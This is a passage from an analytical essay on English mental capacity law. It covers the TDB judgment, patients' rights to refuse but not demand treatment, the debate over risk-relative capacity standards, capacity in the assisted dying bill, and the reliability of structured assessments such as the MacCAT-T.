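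In August 2025 the High Court rejected TDB's challenge on all three grounds, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Judge rejects challenge to lawfulness of Care Act assessment*. Judge Bird noted that TDB was presumed to have capacity. He had seen nothing to suggest concern about TDB's ability to make a specific decision with support, so he held that the council could go ahead without a capacity assessment.

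The Court of Appeal disagreed in September 2026. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) quotes Lord Justice Baker, who had heard KK. He reasoned that a suitably qualified professional must assess a person's capacity whenever there is cause to doubt it, and must do so before the council completes its assessment of that person's needs.

Baker's reasons came mainly from the Care Act. A council has to consider a person's well-being, which includes control over daily life, and it cannot do so properly without knowing which parts of daily life the person can control. It must start by assuming that people are the best judges of their own well-being and must help them take part, which also depends on what they can decide. Some duties refer to capacity directly. For example, if an adult refuses a needs assessment, the council must respect the refusal only if the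 adult has capacity to make it. The regulations on involving people and giving them accessible information support the same conclusion, and under the official guidance, councils should assess capacity when there is concern about a specific decision.

The judgment leaves the presumption of capacity intact but stops councils from using it as a reason not to investigate. A person is presumed to have capacity unless someone proves otherwise, but a council that has noticed warning signs and never looked for proof cannot rely on the lack of it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy considers the reasoning equally relevant to other professionals whose work may depend on someone's capacity.

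Councils now have to recognise when there is reason to doubt someone's capacity, and keep to the Act's test when they assess it. A diagnosis of autism cannot be enough to show incapacity, since section 2(3) rules out unjustified assumptions based on a condition. A run of dangerous choices or a sudden change of character, of the kind the Code describes, is a better reason to question capacity. In *Presumption of capacity*, Karim and Hurst discuss the *Macpherson* case and say that the presumption holds even when someone refuses to be assessed, unless there is clear evidence against it. The council must therefore try to assess the person and record what it learned, but it cannot treat the refusal as failing the test.

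The mental health charity Mind intervened in support of TDB, and Baker called its evidence of poor practice "concerning". He accepted that councils might face more work and some extra cost, but thought a more accurate picture of what people need justified both.

### Refusing is different from demanding

Section 1(4) stops other people from taking a decision away from someone on the ground that it is unwise. It does not oblige anyone to help carry the decision out. Mr Dunn's daughter cannot veto his loan, but a bank could turn him down if he wanted to borrow the £20,000 himself.

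The Court of Appeal explained the medical version of this limit shortly after Parliament passed the Act. Oliver Burke, 45, had a degenerative brain disease that would eventually leave him unable to swallow, so he would need food and water through a tube, but he was likely to stay mentally able until close to death. He feared doctors would decide his life was no longer worth living and stop feeding him. The first judge sided with him and declared that his own decision would determine whether feeding was in his best interests.

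Phillips, Waller and Wall (2005), in *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors*, set that declaration aside, although they agreed that Mr Burke was safe. A capable patient has an absolute right to refuse treatment but no matching right to insist on it. Under the scheme the judges endorsed, the doctor decides which treatments would benefit the patient and offers them, and the patient accepts one or refuses them all, for any reason or none. If the patient wants a different treatment that the doctor thinks unsuitable, the doctor need not provide it but should offer to arrange a second opinion.

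Mr Burke's protection came from the hospital's duty of care, which includes taking reasonable steps to keep a patient alive. The judges said his wish to live would "merely underscore that duty". They added that a doctor who deliberately ended the life of a capable patient by stopping tube feeding against his wishes would have no defence to a charge of murder. The source of the duty makes a practical difference only at the very end of life, when tube feeding may no longer prolong life and may even shorten it. The patient's wish to continue would not bind the doctor then.

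A request for someone to act can still be a refusal of treatment rather than a demand for it. Ms B could not switch off her own ventilator, so she needed someone else to do it. The law still treated her request as a refusal, because each further hour of ventilation without her consent was a trespass. Butler-Sloss said that doctors who felt unable to carry out such a wish had a duty to find others who would, but she did not order any particular doctor to do it. A second hospital that was willing to carry out Ms B's wish had already offered her a bed.

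The limit can take away much of what the rule gives people who depend on carers. In a case before the Court of Appeal (2023), professionals would offer a patient only certain foods because they thought others carried a high risk of choking. The court treated his complaint as a demand for treatment that his doctors did not think suitable. The lower court judge had observed that nobody could compel medical professionals to give treatment they believed was against a patient's clinical needs. The result is defensible, because it would be harsh to make a nurse hand over food that she expects to choke her patient, but it leaves the patient with less freedom than someone with equal capacity who can walk to a shop and take the same risk without asking anyone.

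### Why protect a bad decision?

When MacDonald freed C to refuse dialysis, he borrowed from John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds. Mill held that society may use force against a person to prevent harm to others, but not solely for that person's own good. Other people could still argue and plead with the person, and C's doctors could likewise go on offering dialysis and trying to persuade her. Mill also confined his principle to people whose faculties were mature, so applying it requires some way of telling who is able to choose.

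One of Mill's reasons was that people usually know their own lives better than anyone who might interfere. In an article that Butler-Sloss quoted at length, the philosopher Kim Atkins made the related argument that we can imagine what it is like to be another person but cannot learn this from any number of facts. Insisting on a fully objective decision therefore moves it further from the patient's own point of view. The argument is persuasive about what a person values, but less persuasive about how she will feel in two years' time. As Mr G's grateful patients show, people can misjudge how well they will adapt to a life they have never lived.

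Equal standing is a better justification because it does not depend on people choosing well. Adults without a diagnosis turn down treatment, marry people their friends distrust and make risky loans to acquaintances, and hardly anyone asks them to prove they can reason. If an unwise choice were enough to show incapacity, a person with dementia or schizophrenia would have to choose more sensibly than other adults to keep the same freedom. Butler-Sloss applied this to physical disability, holding that a severely disabled patient who has capacity has the same right to decide as anyone else.

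The rule can also become an excuse for doing nothing. An overworked social worker might visit a man who is hungry and living in filth, write "unwise decision" in his file and close it, because this saves money and sounds respectful. According to Research in Practice (2021), a House of Lords committee complained in 2014 about missing capacity assessments and about professionals who obstructed unwise decisions.

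But the social worker has misread section 1(4), which limits the grounds for finding that someone lacks capacity but does not permit her to stop making enquiries. If his condition or behaviour gives her reason to doubt his capacity, TDB's case means that a qualified professional must assess it before she can lawfully complete his care assessment. Even if he has capacity, she can go back, explain the risks again and offer help that he may find easier to accept. The rule itself therefore does not require neglect. But it does not provide the staff or money for the visits, and a man who understands his situation and turns down every offer may still come to harm. Even then, section 1(4) prevents the council from treating his refusals alone as proof that it may decide for him.

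## Should a riskier decision require more capacity?

Under the unwise-decision rule, a dangerous choice is not on its own proof of incapacity, but a person might still need more capacity to make a dangerous choice than a safe one. This view, called the risk-relative standard, came out of American bioethics in the 1980s. Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, in *Risk and Capacity*, trace it to a presidential commission on medical ethics, which suggested in 1982 that patients may need less capacity "when little turns on the decision". The ethicist James Drane then argued that the standard should become stricter as the risk increases, and proposed tiers of decisions, each with its own test. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had both worked on the commission's report, defended the idea at length in *Deciding for Others*. In their version, the standard depends partly on the harm or benefit the patient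 can expect from the choice.

### Two ways to be wrong

An assessor can mistakenly honour the harmful choice of someone who is unable to decide, or mistakenly overrule someone who is able to. Drane, Buchanan and Brock argued that the first mistake becomes the more serious one as the danger rises, so the assessor should be harder to satisfy.

A simple rule captures the argument. Let *p* be the chance, on the evidence, that the patient is unable to decide. Let *H* be the harm of wrongly honouring the choice, and *A* the wrong of overruling a patient who is able to decide. The assessor should overrule the patient when

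*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *A*

which is the same as saying when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *H*).

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a patient is unable to decide, and *A* is 10. If the patient is choosing between two similar antibiotics, *H* might be 5. Honouring her choice has an expected loss of 1 and overruling it has an expected loss of 8, so the choice stands. If she is refusing treatment that would save her life, *H* might be 90. The expected loss from honouring her refusal is 18, while the expected loss from overruling it is still 8, so the assessor should overrule her. The chance of incapacity above which the assessor should overrule falls from 67 per cent in the first case to 10 per cent in the second, so the patient would have to do much better in the interview to keep control of the second decision.

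The example depends on *A* staying at 10. Overruling someone may also be a greater wrong when more is at stake, as it would have been if doctors had forced dialysis on C. If *A* rose to 90 as well, the cut-off would be 50 per cent. In *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, Berens and Kim (2022) reviewed 41 publications on the question and found that those appealing to a balance of errors, or of autonomy and welfare, generally did not explain that balance in detail.

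### Able to accept but not to refuse

Under a rule that requires more capacity for riskier decisions, a patient may have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Suppose she has pneumonia and her doctor offers an antibiotic with few side effects. If she accepts, little can go wrong and her choice stands. If she refuses, she may die, so under this rule the assessor should overrule her, even though she gave the same interview and showed the same abilities. Buchanan and Brock accepted this consequence of their view.

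The philosopher Mark Wicclair thought the risk-relative standard odd, because a patient deciding whether to take an antibiotic has to understand and compare both outcomes, whichever she chooses. He also worried that assessors would set the standard impossibly high for patients who refuse, and so low for patients who agree that almost anyone would pass. Roth, Meisel and Lidz had described much the same pattern among doctors in 1977, and the risk-relative standard turns it into a principle. Asking the patient also becomes rather pointless if only agreement will count.

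Charles Culver and Bernard Gert objected that the risk-relative standard treats two questions as one, whether a patient is competent and whether anyone may overrule her. They preferred to judge competence first, by her abilities alone. If she was competent, a doctor who wanted to treat her by force would have to admit that he was overruling her and justify it. Under the risk-relative standard, he can declare her incompetent instead. Critics add that a promise never to overrule competent patients gives little protection if patients count as incompetent whenever the danger is great enough.

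The legal scholar Elyn Saks asked who decides what counts as harm. To a committed Jehovah's Witness, a blood transfusion may be worse than death. An assessor who raises the standard of capacity for refusing one because they consider death the worse outcome has already rejected the patient's view of harm. Saks later accepted some sensitivity to risk for extremely consequential decisions, but kept this objection.

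Brock replied that accepting and refusing are separate decisions because they end in different choices and so rest on different reasoning. This is not very convincing, since an undecided patient is following one line of reasoning that could end either way. Ian Wilks gave a better reply, that competence depends on circumstances, including risk, as well as on a person's mental abilities. A tightrope walker who falls once in fifty crossings may be good enough to perform with a net but not without one, although her skill and the rope are the same. The comparison makes asymmetric capacity look coherent, but it does not show that anyone may stop her from going up without the net, a question Culver and Gert wanted to keep separate.

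Other defenders gave up the asymmetry between accepting and refusing treatment. Govert den Hartogh argued that a refusal may be the only reason to investigate a patient's capacity, but that if she is found to lack it, she cannot validly accept the treatment either. He and Brock also reasonably asked critics where they would set a single level of ability for every decision. A level high enough for refusing an amputation would bar many people from simple choices, such as what to have for lunch.

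Of the 41 publications, Berens and Kim counted 22 in favour of requiring more ability as risk rises, 12 in favour of requiring only more evidence of ability, and 7 in favour of neither. Part of the dispute is about the word "competence". Support for a rising threshold appeared in all 12 publications where a single step settles a patient's authority to decide, and in none of the 7 where competence is separate from authority. In English law, an adult with capacity normally has the final say about treatment, which leaves little room for Culver and Gert's second step. Anyone who wants danger to count under this rule has to include it in the judgement of capacity.

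Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young went further in 2022, arguing that an assessor should sometimes find a person incapable of making a decision because the decision is harmful. Their main case was C's refusal of dialysis. A reply, *Against Over-Protectionism* (2022), accepts that riskier decisions require clearer evidence of capacity but rejects stricter criteria.

### Ability, information and evidence

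The slogan that greater risk calls for greater strictness can mean at least three things. We can see how they differ by comparing a £200 loan from Mr Dunn to Colin with a £20,000 loan.

| Claim | What changes when the loan is £20,000 |
|---|---|
| A riskier choice needs more ability | Mr Dunn has to understand and weigh the facts better than he would for £200. |
| A riskier choice involves more information | He has more facts to handle, such as the cost of his future care and Jean's reliance on the savings, but a rough grasp of them is still enough. |
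| A riskier choice needs stronger evidence | A rough grasp is still enough, but the solicitor must be surer that he has it. |

The argument from two errors supports the claim about evidence much better than the claim about ability. In the rule, *p* is the chance that a patient falls short of the ability the decision requires, so that requirement must be fixed before anyone can estimate *p*. Anyone defending the claim about ability has to say that no such fixed level exists and that the stakes help to set the requirement.

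Wilks doubted that it matters in practice whether a riskier decision requires more capacity or only stronger evidence of capacity. Often it doesn't, since a patient facing a more demanding assessor has to perform better either way, but it does when the assessor is already sure of the patient's ability. A doctor who has known a patient for ten years may be certain that the patient's understanding is modest but adequate. If riskier decisions require only stronger evidence, the patient can still make all his own decisions, but if they require more capacity, he loses the right to make the dangerous ones.

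Wicclair thought that people expect more of someone making a risky choice because such choices involve more information. This is plausible for loans. But a deadly decision can be simple, like Ms B's decision about her ventilator. If only the amount and difficulty of the information matter, a choice like hers may require less capacity than choosing a pension.

### Which claim fits English law?

The best-known English statement of the risk-relative standard is in the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992). Miss T was about 20 and 34 weeks pregnant when she went into hospital after a car accident and developed severe pneumonia. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had never joined the faith. After time alone with her mother, and while taking a strong painkiller, she told a nurse, without being asked, that she did not want a blood transfusion. A doctor assured her that transfusions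 were seldom necessary after a Caesarean and that other fluids were available. She signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. Her baby was stillborn, and she was soon sedated and on a ventilator in intensive care.

Her father and boyfriend went to court. The first judge found that she had capacity when she refused, but that her refusal did not cover an emergency nobody had warned her about, so doctors could give her blood. The Court of Appeal agreed with the result. Lord Donaldson thought the evidence would also have justified finding that she was in no condition to decide, or that her mother's influence had undermined her decision. In his guidance to doctors he wrote, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." He also said that any doubt should be resolved in favour of preserving life, which concerns what to do when the evidence is unclear, not how much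 ability a patient needs. The appeal did not depend on either remark.

Parliament did not put Donaldson's sentence into the Act. In 1993 the Law Commission had "some difficulty" with the idea of a greater capacity, as distinct from an ability to understand more, or more significant, information. It thought a broad understanding should be enough for any decision. Section 3(4) of the Act follows the same approach, since the relevant information covers the foreseeable consequences of each option and a serious decision usually has more of them. I think the Act's wording supports the conclusion of Shipsides and colleagues that it makes risky decisions harder only through the information they involve.

 

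This also removes the asymmetry, because a patient must be able to handle the consequences of both accepting and refusing, whichever she prefers. Sir James Munby, a senior family judge, confirmed in 2021 that courts applying the Act ask whether a person can make a decision about the treatment, rather than examining capacity to consent and capacity to refuse separately.

The claim about evidence also fails in court, because the Act uses the ordinary civil standard of proof, which in terms of the rule above is a cut-off of 50 per cent whatever the stakes. The Law Commission had assumed that judges would ask for more proof when the consequences were graver. Since the person alleging incapacity has to prove it, this would presumably have made grave decisions harder to take away from people, the reverse of what Drane wanted. But in a child protection case in 2008, the House of Lords held that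 there is only one civil standard and that serious consequences do not raise it. In a later case about whether patients must believe their diagnosis, the Court of Appeal held that judges should apply section 3(1) "without any gloss", and requiring greater capacity for graver decisions looks like a gloss.

Risk still affects how much work an assessor should do. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), doctors took a man's repeated refusals of life-saving treatment at face value although he showed symptoms of a mental disorder. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to life because the doctors should have established whether his refusals were valid before relying on them. Outside court, Shipsides and colleagues think a fairly weak basis is enough for the reasonable belief that section 5 requires in an emergency, when a life is at risk and there is little time to investigate.

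Clinicians do not always follow the statute strictly. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists in three jurisdictions, several described raising the threshold itself as the risk increased. One case concerned a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. An assessor had found that she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The psychiatrist may have lowered the threshold, or the woman may have had easier facts to weigh. The finding alone does not show which happened, so clinicians could apply a risk-relative standard under the Act without anyone noticing.

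### The test case of assisted dying

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have let adults in England and Wales who had capacity and less than six months to live get medical help to end their lives. The first version ran out of time after members of the House of Lords tabled hundreds of amendments (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). Labour MP Lauren Edwards reintroduced it in June 2026, but MPs voted it down at second reading on 11 September (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*). In *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, Mullock (2026) expects the debate to continue.

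The Bill used the Act's capacity test rather than setting its own. This also brought in the Act's duty of support, which would have obliged doctors to help a patient become able to decide whether to end her own life. In Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026), the barrister Alex Ruck Keene, a co-author of *Risk and Capacity*, warned MPs that they would be choosing to include people who struggle with such a decision rather than exclude them. He did not say that this was wrong, but noted that some people might fear that helping a person to be able to decide could become, even inadvertently, helping her to decide to die. The Complex Life and Death Decisions group, with which he works, raised ethical, legal and clinical problems with the support duty and with adopting the Act's test at all.

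Separating ability, information and evidence makes these doubts easier to understand. Requiring a patient to understand more information might not protect her much. She would have to grasp her prognosis, the other care available and what the drugs do, but the main consequence, death, is easy to state. The Act's standard of proof would not require more certainty either. On the ordinary approach, a doctor who saw a 45 per cent chance that the patient was unable to decide would still have to find that she had capacity. That approach protects a patient who refuses treatment from having it forced on her, but it would help a patient who requests lethal drugs to qualify for them.

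The Bill mainly added more checks. Nugent (2026), a campaigner who supports the Bill, writes in the summary *UK End of Life Bill* that two doctors would have assessed each request at least seven days apart, a review panel would have considered the case, and there would normally have been a further 14 days for reflection. Repeated assessments can catch careless mistakes and changes of mind, but they do not raise the standard that each doctor applies, and both doctors may overlook the same problem.

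Parliament could write a stricter test for assisted dying alone. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, reports that capacity is the central precondition wherever assisted dying is legal, and finds some agreement that more serious and lasting interventions call for higher requirements. The asymmetry objection has less force here than it did for the antibiotic, because a patient who asks for lethal drugs is asking someone else to act, and a stricter test for that request would not affect her right to refuse treatment. The stricter test would, however, exclude dying people who meet the Act's ordinary standard but not the higher one, probably among them some people with learning disabilities, whom the Bill was deliberately written to include.

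## How do clinicians measure capacity, and how reliable are the measures?

A stricter standard of capacity, for assisted dying or anything else, would protect people only if assessors could reliably tell who meets it. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to make assessments more uniform by turning the legal test into structured interviews with scores. Most follow a model developed by the American psychologist Thomas Grisso and psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum.

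### The four abilities and the Act

*Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) sets out the four abilities the model requires of a patient: understanding the relevant information, appreciating what it means for their own situation, reasoning with it to compare the options, and expressing a choice. Each ability is a matter of degree, but the judgement about capacity has to be yes or no. The Act also lists four abilities, which differ slightly from these.

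| Grisso and Appelbaum | The Act | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Understand | Closely |
| No separate ability | Retain | The model tests memory indirectly, by asking patients to repeat what they heard |
| Appreciation | No separate ability | Assessors have to fit it under "understand" or "use or weigh" |
| Reasoning | Use or weigh | Partly |
| Expressing a choice | Communicate | Partly, because a patient who can speak but cannot make up her mind fails only the first |

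*Re C* included something like appreciation, since the second stage of Thorpe's test was believing the information. Parliament did not include belief in the Act, so an English assessor whose patient denies being ill has to show that the denial stops the patient understanding or using the information. It often will. But a man who attributes his voices to stress might still take an antipsychotic to help him sleep, after sensibly comparing that benefit with the side effects. He does not appreciate that he is ill, yet he may well be able to use or weigh the information that matters to the decision.

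A person can also have appreciation but fail "use or weigh". For example, a woman whose anorexia overrides what she knows may still fully accept that the danger applies to her. Some critics suspect that assessors' own values influence their judgements of appreciation.

The parts of the Act's test that are easiest to measure rarely decide disputes in court. In the Court of Protection cases that *Taking capacity seriously* examined, "retain" and "communicate" never decided a dispute, whereas "use or weigh" often did. Understanding is more straightforward. *Broad concepts and messy realities* sorted the reasons given by judges and expert witnesses in 131 cases into nine kinds. Reasons about whether someone could grasp the information were linked to "understand" 90 per cent of the time.

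### The MacArthur study

Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) tested the abilities in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*. They recruited hospital patients in three American cities: 75 with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, 92 with major depression and 82 with angina. They matched each of the 249 patients with a healthy person from the community who was of the same sex and race and similar in age, education and occupation.

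The study used three instruments, which tested understanding, appreciation and reasoning. To test understanding, the researchers described a disorder and its treatments and asked people to explain them in their own words. To test appreciation, they asked patients whether they accepted that they had the disorder and that treatment might help. Patients scored badly only if they denied symptoms recorded in their notes, or insisted that treatment was useless even after the interviewer challenged their reasons. To test reasoning, the researchers asked people to recommend a treatment for an imaginary patient, explain why, and solve short problems, including ones about probability.

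The researchers set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so low that fewer than 5 per cent of any control group would count as impaired. For appreciation, they used a cut-off they called extremely conservative.

| Group | Understanding | Reasoning | Appreciation | Impaired on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 28.0% | 24.0% | 22.6% | 51.9% |
| Depression | 5.4% | 7.6% | 11.9% | 23.9% |
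| Angina | 7.3% | 0% | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| Controls | 2.4% | 2.0% | Not tested | 4.0% |

(The separate angina figures add up to only 9.7 per cent, so one of the published numbers for that group is probably slightly wrong.)

Nearly half of the patients with schizophrenia performed adequately on every measure soon after being admitted to a psychiatric ward, which is strong evidence against the status approach. But the diagnosis is still informative, since patients with schizophrenia were far more likely than the controls to perform badly.

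In the depressed group, 22 of the 92 patients were impaired on at least one measure, but hardly any were impaired on more than one, so the number who appear to lack capacity depends heavily on the standard used. A court that asked only about understanding would have had concerns about five of these patients, compared with roughly three times as many if it had also asked about appreciation. The two psychiatric groups also rejected treatment for different reasons. Patients with schizophrenia most often believed that the treatment was meant to harm them, while patients with depression most often believed that they were "too sick" for anything to help.

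The groups barely differed in their ability to express a choice. Only 2.7 per cent of the patients with schizophrenia could not say which treatment they would recommend, compared with 12.2 per cent of their healthy controls.

Explaining the information again in smaller pieces helped every group. Patients with schizophrenia scored 4.7 out of 10 for understanding after hearing it all at once, and 6.2 after hearing it again, one paragraph at a time. An assessor who stops after the first explanation will therefore judge some capable people incapable, an error the Act's duty of support is meant to prevent.

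An "impaired" score was one that few healthy people would get. Nobody had shown that people who scored lower could not make a decision, so these percentages are not rates of legal incapacity. Doctors asked the researchers not to approach certain patients, often because they were too disturbed, so the study probably missed some of the worst cases.

### Inside a MacCAT-T interview

Grisso and Appelbaum thought their research instruments were too long and too hypothetical for use on a ward, so they developed the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) for clinicians. It is an interview about the patient's own illness and the treatment they are being offered. *The MacCAT-T* (1997) tested it on 40 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 40 matched members of the community.

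Suppose Mr Hale is in hospital because he hears voices, and his doctor recommends an antipsychotic tablet. The interviewer first gets his diagnosis, symptoms and proposed treatment from his notes and the staff. She tells him what the doctors think is wrong and asks him to say it back in his own words. Then she asks whether he agrees with the doctors.

Next she describes the options. Dornan, Kennedy and colleagues (2015), in *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, used three: one antipsychotic, a different antipsychotic, or no medication. Patients heard two points for and two against each option, twelve in all. Mr Hale has to explain these too, and say whether he thinks the treatment could do him any good. The interviewer then explores his reasoning, including how he compares the options and what each would mean for his daily life. Finally she asks him to choose.

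She gives each answer two points if it is adequate, one if it is partly adequate and none if it is inadequate. The points give separate scores of up to 6 for understanding, 8 for reasoning and 4 for appreciation. If Mr Hale says, "You think I've got schizophrenia and the tablets would quieten the voices, but it's my neighbour doing it with a transmitter," he has understood what he was told but shown poor appreciation. The interview usually takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013).

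The MacCAT-T has no pass mark. A total score would be misleading because a patient can do well on three abilities and lack capacity for want of the fourth. A mark for each ability would not work well either, since Grisso and Appelbaum argued that how much ability a patient needs varies with the disorder, the treatment and the probable consequences. (Letting the consequences count in this way comes close to the risk-relative standard, which the Act does not adopt.)

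Any cutoff would also be somewhat arbitrary. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* compared two ways of setting cutoffs for the ability to consent to research. With cutoffs based on healthy people's scores, 31 of 37 people with Alzheimer's disease fell short on at least one ability. With cutoffs based on expert judgement, 23 did, so the choice of method would have determined whether eight people could decide for themselves.

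The interview does not suit everyone. Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, found that some patients who clearly had capacity thought it demeaning to repeat things they obviously knew. Others struggled to concentrate during the long explanations, so the interview may have tested their memory more than their understanding. A written information sheet can help these patients. No interview of this kind shows whether someone who talks sensibly about a decision will act on it later.

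The Capacity to Consent to Treatment Instrument presents an imaginary medical problem, as Hewins, Zienius and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Effects of Brain Tumours upon Medical Decision-Making Capacity*. Because everyone faces the same problem, scores are easy to compare, but an assessor learns less about the decision the patient really has to make. *Capacity to Consent in Healthcare* (Morena, Lippi and colleagues, 2024) describes instruments related to the MacCAT-T for consent to research and for psychiatric advance directives, which record a person's wishes about future treatment.

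Simple tests of mental functioning are even quicker. In one study that Hewins and colleagues reviewed, patients with suspected brain tumours named as many animals as they could in a minute and tried to learn a name and address. Together, the two tasks flagged every patient who lacked capacity according to the MacCAT-T assessment, but a third of the patients flagged had capacity. The tasks are therefore accurate enough for deciding whom to assess properly, but clearly not for deciding whether to override a patient's choice.

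### Do assessors agree with one another?

Experienced doctors can disagree widely about whether a patient has the capacity to consent. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), Marson and colleagues showed five experienced doctors videotaped interviews with 45 older people, 16 healthy and 29 with mild Alzheimer's disease. The doctors did not know who had the diagnosis. They agreed 98 per cent of the time about the healthy people but only 56 per cent of the time about the patients.

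With a yes-or-no question, people will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. For Marson's patients with Alzheimer's disease, kappa was 0.14, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

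Cairns and colleagues got a far better result at the Maudsley Hospital in London. Two interviewers separately assessed 55 newly admitted psychiatric patients, one to seven days apart. Each used the MacCAT-T and an ordinary clinical interview to decide whether the patient had capacity to make a treatment decision. They agreed on 91 per cent of the patients. One interviewer judged that 24 patients lacked capacity and the other judged that 25 did, so they would have agreed on roughly 51 per cent by chance. Kappa was therefore (0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.82.

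Marson's doctors disagreed even though they all watched the same standardised interview, so structured interviews do not by themselves remove disagreement. The mix of patients probably explains much of the difference in agreement between Marson's study and the Maudsley's. People with mild Alzheimer's disease are often borderline cases, while an acute psychiatric ward has many patients who are clearly able or clearly unable to decide. Agreement at the Maudsley may therefore be a poor guide to how assessors would cope with someone like Mr Dunn.

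Agreement in the Maudsley study was higher when clinicians had background information on the patient. Four senior clinicians read transcripts of the first interviews and applied the definition from the draft bill that became the Act. Their average kappa was 0.60. For the second set of interviews, they also had a summary of about 200 words on each patient, and kappa rose to 0.84. They had more practice by then, which may have helped. The summaries covered psychiatric history and the risk of harm, so some of the extra agreement could also come from a shared reaction to the patient's past rather than a better view of the patient's abilities.

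The separate scores were less stable than the overall judgements. When an interviewer and a senior clinician scored the same interview, with the summary available, kappa was above 0.8 for every ability. Across two separate interviews, it was 0.71 for appreciation, 0.65 for understanding, 0.54 for reasoning and 0.33 for expressing a choice. Many studies of the MacCAT-T report only agreement on the same interview, but in ordinary practice a second assessor asks their own questions on another day. In Bilanakis and colleagues' study, for example, three Greek psychiatrists agreed almost perfectly, but two of them always scored a recording of an interview that the third had carried out.

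When the Maudsley raters discussed the patients they had disagreed about, they found that they differed over how much inconsistency to tolerate. Some were satisfied if a patient reasoned well at some point in the interview or briefly showed insight. Others thought any non-trivial contradiction was enough to show incapacity. Neither the interview nor the statutory definition settled which view was right. The raters also admitted they had probably been more willing to find capacity in patients who accepted treatment.

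None of these figures shows that the assessors were right. Researchers can check a pregnancy test by waiting to see who has a baby, but there is no such independent check on capacity. Cairns and colleagues accept that, for this reason, they could not test the validity of their judgements. Assessors with the same training may agree because they make the same mistake, as the judge thought the experts had done in KK's case.

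The closest available check is whether scores change in line with other evidence. Dornan and colleagues interviewed 37 patients in a secure hospital in Dublin twice, on average 323 days apart. MacCAT-T scores for understanding, reasoning and appreciation all improved as symptoms eased, and the number of patients whose own psychiatrists thought they were unable to make a treatment choice fell from nine to two. This is some evidence that the MacCAT-T measures something real, although the comparison was still with another clinician's opinion.

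### How many patients lack capacity?

Staff on general hospital wards seem to miss most patients who lack capacity. In 2004, Raymont, Bingley and colleagues studied 302 consecutive patients admitted with acute medical problems, using the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview, and estimated that at least 40 per cent lacked capacity (*Prevalence of mental incapacity in medical inpatients and associated risk factors*). The patients' doctors had identified only a small number of those who lacked capacity, according to Science News' *Medical Decisions in Question*.

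Hewins and colleagues describe a study of 100 patients with suspected brain tumours, in which neurosurgeons did somewhat better. A quarter of the patients could not validly consent to surgery, and the surgical team had failed to identify almost half of these patients.

A likely reason is that these patients agreed with their doctors, and doctors seldom test the capacity of patients who do. Grisso and Appelbaum cite a study in which about 7 per cent of psychiatric inpatients refused treatment, far below the share of patients in Grisso and Appelbaum's own sample who had impaired abilities. Patients who agree without being able to decide usually get the treatment their doctors recommend, so the harm is easy to miss. But nobody has asked whether the treatment is in their best interests, and some of them agree to serious decisions, such as a move to a nursing home.

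Incapacity is more common on psychiatric wards, at least soon after admission. Gareth Owen and colleagues assessed 338 consecutive adults admitted to three wards in London, a median of two days after they arrived. NEJM Clinician reports that 60 per cent lacked capacity to make decisions about treatment, including 97 per cent of patients with mania and 81 per cent of those with schizophrenia. Hindmarch and colleagues give the figure for depression as 31 per cent.

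Reviews that pool many studies give lower figures. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a review of 37 studies of psychiatric patients, in which a median of 29 per cent lacked capacity for treatment decisions. Half of the results fell between 22 and 44 per cent. Another review, of people with schizophrenia and similar disorders, found that between 26 and 67 per cent were able to make medical decisions. The studies covered different kinds of patients at different stages of illness and used different methods, so there is no single true rate for them to find. Owen's figures are for people in the first days of a crisis, when incapacity is probably most common.

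The method matters particularly in depression. Hindmarch and colleagues describe a study in which doctors using unaided judgement found only one of 35 depressed inpatients unable to consent to drug treatment. Owen, using structured assessments, found nearly a third of depressed patients unable to consent. The patients were not the same, but depression's effect on capacity is also easy to miss because a depressed person's reasons often sound reasonable. Hindmarch and colleagues found that depression mainly impairs appreciation, which they thought existing instruments probably measure poorly. A patient may score well by agreeing that she is depressed and that treatment helps people, even if she cannot imagine a future in which she feels better.

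### Tests in the Court of Protection

Judges make very little use of these measures. In *The Use of Neuroscience and Psychological Measurement in England's Court of Protection*, McWilliams, Fleming and colleagues (2020) reviewed all 408 of the court's judgments published up to January 2019. Only 50 mentioned any structured measure of the mind or brain, and only one mentioned a standardised measure of capacity itself.

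The most common measures were IQ and the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short screening test for dementia. Witnesses mostly used them to show that someone had an impairment, not that the person was unable to decide. Judges referred to a structured measure only six times when deciding whether someone had the abilities the Act requires. Published judgments are a small and unrepresentative share of the court's work, and tests may be more common in undisputed cases.

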